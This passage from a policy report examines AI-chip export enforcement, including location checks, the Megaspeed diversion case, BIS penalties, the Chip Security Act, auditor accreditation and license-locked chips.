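DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would make the US government seem to be increasing its control over American AI technology. It accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association and CSIS also warn that a badly designed requirement could damage trust in American chips. The delay method faces the same objection, because a customer may object to any check that the US government requires.

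Supporters expect the opposite effect. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification, the United States must either restrict exports to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, both of which are worse for American interests. If officials could see that chips stayed in Malaysia, they might allow more exports there. AI Frontiers suggests that this could help American companies sell to countries on good terms with both the United States and China.

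None of these sources estimates how location checks would affect sales. The effect would probably depend on what customers got in return. A check added to the existing license requirements is only another burden, but one that led to faster licenses or fewer inspections could be attractive. Customers who disliked the checks would also need another supplier with comparable chips before they could switch. China's questions to Nvidia show that even a proposal can cause trouble for a seller, but not how buyers in Singapore or Malaysia would react.

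An honest operator's routine work should be modest. With 8,000 accelerators and 36 replacements a year, 15 minutes of paperwork per replacement would take nine hours a year. The operator would also have to explain occasional outages. Older equipment could add work, and 快科技 notes that Nvidia hasn't specified whether its new requirement covers machines customers already have.

False alarms would burden operators much more if a missed reply automatically stopped deliveries or led to a fine. An operator shouldn't lose its next shipment because a cable failed. If the regulator responds to the first alarm by asking for an explanation, and penalizes only operators who can't produce the chips or a credible record of what happened to them, an honest company would lose only a little time to most false alarms.

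## What has to follow a failed check: reporting, investigation and penalties

A failed check can show a regulator that 300 servers are missing, but it can't recover them or stop the buyer from ordering more. Avellar and Grunewald note that their verification methods detect violations but don't enforce compliance on their own. Someone has to investigate a suspected violation and act if it is confirmed. Megaspeed's closed boxes were a failed check of this kind. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but another 17,544 GB300 chips reached it that November, and the US government took a further year to blacklist it.

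### From the alert to the penalty

Whoever first learns of a failed check may have little reason to report it. Nvidia would notice if chips stopped reporting to its Fleet Intelligence tool, a hired auditor would notice empty racks, and a seller's staff would notice boxes that a customer won't open. Unless BIS officials did the check themselves, they learn of the failure only if someone tells them.

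A seller that can't resolve a red flag may submit the facts to BIS, but it may also just drop the sale. Dropping the sale protects the seller, but the customer can then go to another supplier who doesn't know about the problem. Jensen Huang could not tell the Senate when Nvidia had informed the Commerce Department that it no longer sold to Megaspeed. A duty to report failed checks would make BIS much less dependent on the seller's choice to come forward.

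Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 servers at the hypothetical data center in Malaysia stop answering location checks. A workable procedure might have these steps, with illustrative deadlines:

1. On the day the servers miss their deadline, the chip maker tells the operator and BIS.
2. The operator has a week to explain the failure and provide evidence.
3. If the explanation isn't convincing, sellers hold the operator's new orders, and BIS or an auditor visits within two weeks.
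4. If the visitor can't find the servers, BIS restricts the operator within days, even if nobody knows where they went.
5. Investigators trace the servers, and BIS or the Justice Department decides on fines or charges.

BIS can lift a restriction if the servers turn up, so it can act on less evidence than a court would need. A prosecutor has to prove who moved the servers and what that person knew, which can take years. If BIS waits for the prosecutor, the operator can keep buying chips.

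People who profit from a sale also shouldn't be able to lift a hold on it. In the Super Micro case, two defendants allegedly worked to lift holds that their own company's compliance team had placed on shipments.

### What the authorities can impose

| Measure | Who decides | Whom it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on sales | The seller | The seller and partners that follow its instructions | Resellers may still have stock |
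| "Is informed" letter | BIS | The company that receives it | Other suppliers may not know about it |
| License denial | BIS | The applicant, for that shipment | Has no effect on chips already delivered |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Anyone supplying the listed company with items under US export rules | The buyer can set up a new company |
| Fine | BIS | The company or person that broke the rules | Hard to collect from a shell company abroad |
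| Prosecution | Justice Department | The people and companies charged | Needs strong evidence and, for prison, an arrest |

An "is informed" letter tells a company that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. BIS can send one quickly because it doesn't have to publish a rule first. Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and that it blocked the company voluntarily in June 2025 (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). After Huang's closed-door interview in the House, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025. That list should show whether BIS warned anyone else.

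The Entity List reaches much further. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies to add. A listing restricts future supplies but leaves the company with the chips it already has. Refusing to supply replacement chips puts little pressure on the company, because at the annual replacement rate of 0.45%, one with 86,000 accelerators would lose fewer than 400 a year.

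For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The maximum civil fine for diverting a $120 million order would be $240 million, but only a company with assets that US authorities can reach is likely to pay it. A willful violation is also a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

### When diversion pays

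If an operator cares only about money, diversion pays when:

G > p × L

G is what the operator gains from the diversion, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the operator, and L is what the operator loses if they do. The chance p depends on how likely a check is to detect the diversion and how likely that detection is to lead to a penalty. If the authorities never act on failed checks, p is zero however good the checks are.

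Suppose an established operator can make a $24 million profit by selling 300 servers to a smuggler, and punishment would cost it $100 million in fines and lost business. Diversion is then profitable on average if p, the probability of punishment, is below 24%. All the values in the table are illustrative.

| Detection | Follow-up | Chance of detection | Chance that detection leads to a penalty | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
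|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 10% | 20% | $2 million | $22 million |
| High | Weak | 95% | 20% | $19 million | $5 million |
| Low | Strong | 10% | 90% | $9 million | $15 million |
| High | Strong | 95% | 90% | $85.5 million | −$61.5 million |

In this example, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 95% makes diversion less attractive, but the operator still expects to gain from it if only one detection in five leads to a penalty. Strong follow-up isn't enough either if the chance of detection is low.

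A shell company is much harder to deter. One that has spent $1 million on registration, a website and rented space can't lose more than that, so a $24 million gain is worthwhile even if punishment is certain. One solution would be to require new buyers to pay a deposit, refunded if their chips pass checks for several years. With high detection, a deposit of about $28 million would cancel out the gain if follow-up is strong, but it would have to be about $126 million, more than the servers cost, if follow-up is weak.

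Delays also increase the gain from cheating. Suppose an operator earns an extra $2 million a month by lending its chips to a forbidden user, and its expected loss is $20 million. It profits if it can continue for more than ten months.

The formula doesn't account for a manager who might refuse to take part for fear of prison, even if the company would profit, or for a smuggler who might misjudge the odds. The gain also depends on how badly Chinese buyers want the chips. Transformer expected that allowing more legal sales to China would reduce demand for smuggled chips, though not for Nvidia's best ones, which remained banned.

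### How long the authorities took over Megaspeed

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a short timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on November 16, 2026. With the later events added, it looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
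| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents and Singapore officers carry out an end-use check |
| November 2025 | At least 17,544 more GB300 chips reach Megaspeed |
| November 16, 2026 | The two departments confirm a criminal investigation |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS announces that Megaspeed and six related companies will join the Entity List |
| November 24, 2026 | The landlord DayOne begins telling lenders that it is cutting ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit |
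| December 8, 2026 | Prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case that some diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers |

The first steps were quick. Within about a month of the records request, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US officials had visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The departments didn't say where the visit took place or what the officials found. It was presumably in Singapore, since Singapore officers took part, but most of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia.

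The Entity List decision came about 17 months after the sales stop. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), it covers companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including the Malaysian unit Speedmatrix. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were helping to divert advanced chips or would do so in future, but did not say that they had diverted any.

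BIS therefore didn't have to prove diversion before restricting Megaspeed. If it had listed the company in the summer of 2025, every supplier of the November chips would have needed a license. Megaspeed might still have gotten some of the chips through an unlisted company, but that would have been harder.

There may have been good reasons to delay the blacklisting. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation sometime after the June 2025 visit, and a public listing can prompt suspects to destroy records or move equipment. In the meantime, the FBI asked Indonesian police for help tracing the chips, so the investigation was active. But Megaspeed already knew that investigators were interested in it because they had questioned its chief executive. The listing also came two weeks after the scandal over Huang and a former Megaspeed executive began, which suggests that publicity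 affected the timing. Gioino reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner. According to IANS, Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

DayOne reacted within a day of the announcement. Malaysiakini reports that DayOne is moving to terminate its contract with Speedmatrix, so the eviction may not be complete. A landlord can put more immediate pressure on an operator than a fine can, because servers without power earn nothing. But an eviction also forces the operator to move the machines that investigators may want to count. It would have been better to inspect the machines, with Malaysia's consent, before announcing the listing, but the public accounts don't show whether anyone did.

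### Where US penalties stop working

US export rules apply to chips in Malaysia, but US officials need the host government's help to search a building, seize records or arrest someone there. That government may be investigating a different offense. Wong (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Singapore is helping the United States enforce its chip controls while investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of Singapore law. A company could break the US rules without lying to anyone in Singapore, and in that case a Singapore court might have no offense to punish.

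After investigating Megaspeed's former chief executive, Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). They also believed she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

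The two US departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That figure doesn't show how many will be convicted, and some defendants may never come to trial, since two of the four in the Super Micro case are fugitives. The departments also say that total penalties in export cases are 18 times as high as under the previous administration. They gave no amounts, and a few large settlements, such as the $140 million one in July 2025, could account for much of the increase.

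A reseller that breaks the rules can disappear before anyone notices that the chips are gone, and the "knowledge" standard usually protects the companies higher up the supply chain. Those companies could still help the regulator by writing inspection rights into their contracts and requiring each reseller to pass them on to the next buyer. An inspector would then have legal grounds to ask for access, but no way to force entry.

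BIS also has few people to follow up on alerts. If location checks produced even 500 credible alerts a year, visiting each site once would require about a third as many visits as the end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2023. Better detection could therefore identify more missing chips without leading to more investigations.

US officials can't recover chips that are already in China. They can restrict the Chinese company using the chips, prosecute the people who sent them and make the next shipment harder, but the chips will probably keep running for years. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress notes in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that export controls do nothing to reduce the potential misuse of chips that have already been smuggled.

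Follow-up depends on political will as well as staff. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would care for much longer. The new rules and the defense bill suggest that it does now, but an administration could keep every check running and still decide not to punish a large trading partner's companies.

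### The rules since November 19, 2026

BIS's new rule gives it more ways to respond to a failed check in Southeast Asia, because advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand now usually need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers transfers within those countries, and exporters must report exempt sales to US-headquartered buyers. Chips can also go missing from an American company's data center, though US courts have jurisdiction over the parent company.

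BIS can withhold licenses, so it could make future ones depend on the results of checks, or require an operator to consent in advance to unannounced visits. Burga reports that BIS has already required applicants for its National Validated End User status to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country, and that it named delay checks as one possible method.

The new requirement is already hurting honest buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told server builders to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Stopping shipments to four whole countries is cruder than stopping them to one operator that failed a check, but it prevents a shell company from ordering under a new name.

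The second part of the rule covers remote access. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in third countries. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

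BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much computing a chip can do. Burga equates 26.9 million TPP with 1,700 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Those servers would draw roughly 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS asks exporters to examine a data center more closely.

BIS adds linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among buildings that share computing resources over a network. The license requirement can also apply to a change of use, so an operator that buys chips for a permitted customer has to consider the rule again before switching to a Chinese customer. But a Chinese developer could still rent smaller numbers of chips at unconnected sites or use a shell company to hide its identity, and a delay check would reveal neither.

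Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, so BIS may still change the threshold or other details.

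### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The March version is described here unless otherwise noted, and the final text may differ.

The bill would require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism". The passages Rehman quotes define this as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Periodic on-site audits and delay checks both count, and Newsroom America also lists statements by the company itself. The Commerce Department would choose which options to require, and could require only one.

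This flexibility lets Commerce use audits where chips have no internet connection, but it also lets Commerce accept a weak method. BIS learns very little from a dishonest operator's signed statement that its chips are in Malaysia. The bill's aim is also narrower than keeping chips at their declared locations, because a chip that moves from Singapore to Malaysia hasn't gone to a destination of concern. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred, so it may not cover chips already abroad that stay with their present owner.

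The reporting duty could be more important. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, once they have had a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or check the result. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. They would therefore have to report a chip that did not respond, even without any sign that it was in China. If Commerce chose audits as the mechanism, they would presumably also have to report a customer's refusal to open its boxes. Under such a rule, Nvidia would have been legally required to report its experience at Megaspeed.

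The deadlines have become longer since 2025:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| A rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

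These are maximum times, and Commerce could act sooner. Some critics called the original 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, according to Transformer. That is a good reason for a long deadline on new hardware, but a weaker reason for one on delay checks, which can use keys already in the chips, or on a reporting rule.

Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the main criticism, that "periodic" audits need not be random. The text doesn't prevent Commerce from requiring random visits, though, so the department could fix the problem in its own regulations. Rehman also objects that the bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, an auditor may have to rely on the operator's list.

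By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support on December 3. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, confirms that the act is in it.

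Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote as early as that week. The Senate and the president would then have to approve the bill. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the reporters the package would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licenses for remote access. A future administration could not drop that requirement as easily as it could withdraw BIS's own rule. The Blackwell ban would probably keep smuggling profitable, so following up on failed checks would matter more.

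### Accredited auditors

Private auditors could make many of the visits that BIS lacks the staff for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit these auditors, and say it could make verification a condition of an export. They would also let accredited auditors review whether exporters had checked their customers properly. BIS could then send its own officials mainly to sites where an auditor had found a problem.

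The strongest objection is that an auditor usually depends on the company that pays it. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Megaspeed chose the American law firm it hired to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), though the firm may still do careful work.

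The threat of losing accreditation might not deter an auditor from taking a bribe. Grunewald's cost estimate comes to about $3,000 a visit, so a small firm that made 100 visits a year would take in $300,000. A smuggler with a $120 million shipment could easily offer more than that for one false report. Higher fees would help, because the auditor would have more to lose.

BIS could also assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that all exporters contribute to, and have them send their findings to BIS before the operator sees them. It could then repeat some visits. If an auditor falsified ten reports a year and BIS rechecked a random 5% of all reports, it would have about a 40% chance of rechecking at least one of the false ones. Rechecking 20% would raise the chance to 89%, and would mean 168 repeat visits for the 840 visits a year that a million chips would need. BIS would have to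 make the repeat visits within days, or a dishonest auditor could claim that the chips had been moved after the first visit.

Accrediting auditors would increase the number of failed checks that reach BIS. But auditors can't impose fines or force their way into a building, so BIS would still need enough staff and a willingness to respond to those checks.

### Chips that need a renewed license

If a chip stopped working without a valid operating license, part of the penalty would take effect automatically, even in China. An operating license is different from an export license, which authorizes a shipment. Representative Bill Foster plans to propose operating licenses for advanced GPUs, and Burga lists a version called offline licensing among the features that BIS could reward.

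In a simple design, the chip maker sends the owner a signed digital license for one particular chip, valid for a set period or amount of computing. The owner can load the license from a file, so the chip doesn't need a constant internet connection. The chip checks the signature and runs normally until the license expires. The owner then has to ask for another, which the chip maker can refuse if the chip has failed a location check. Without a renewal, the chip could shut down, or it could slow its connections to other chips, which would make it much less useful for training large models.

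This would reduce the gain from diversion instead of adding to the loss. Suppose a chip costs $50,000 and would normally run for five years, but its license lasts only three months. A smuggler's customer would get at most 5% of its working life, worth about $2,500 if each month has the same value. Few people would then want to buy a shell company's chips, so it would matter little that the company has nothing to lose.

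But the feature has to be very hard to remove. Buyers in China could work on the chips in their own laboratories, perhaps with the state's help, and one software flaw could unlock thousands of them. Burga therefore advises against selling such chips to China on the assumption that the locks will hold. He also expects some of the features to need years of research.

A mistake, or an attack on the licensing service, could shut down honest owners' data centers, as with region locking. A longer license gives everyone more time to correct mistakes, but it also lets a smuggler's customer use the chip for longer. Foreign governments may worry most about a deliberate refusal to renew a license. A company in Malaysia that had obeyed every rule would depend on an American company, and perhaps on the US government, to let it keep using hardware it had paid for.

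Burga would make the feature voluntary. Under his proposal, a company in a country with a high risk of diversion could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a license, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Chip makers would have to show that the features worked, and BIS could withdraw the certification if someone defeated them. The 1,700 limit came from the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026, so the proposal probably needs a new legal basis. BIS could offer a similar choice under the new license requirement, for example by deciding applications for certified chips faster. Customers who didn't trust the lock could still apply for ordinary chips and agree to more inspections instead.
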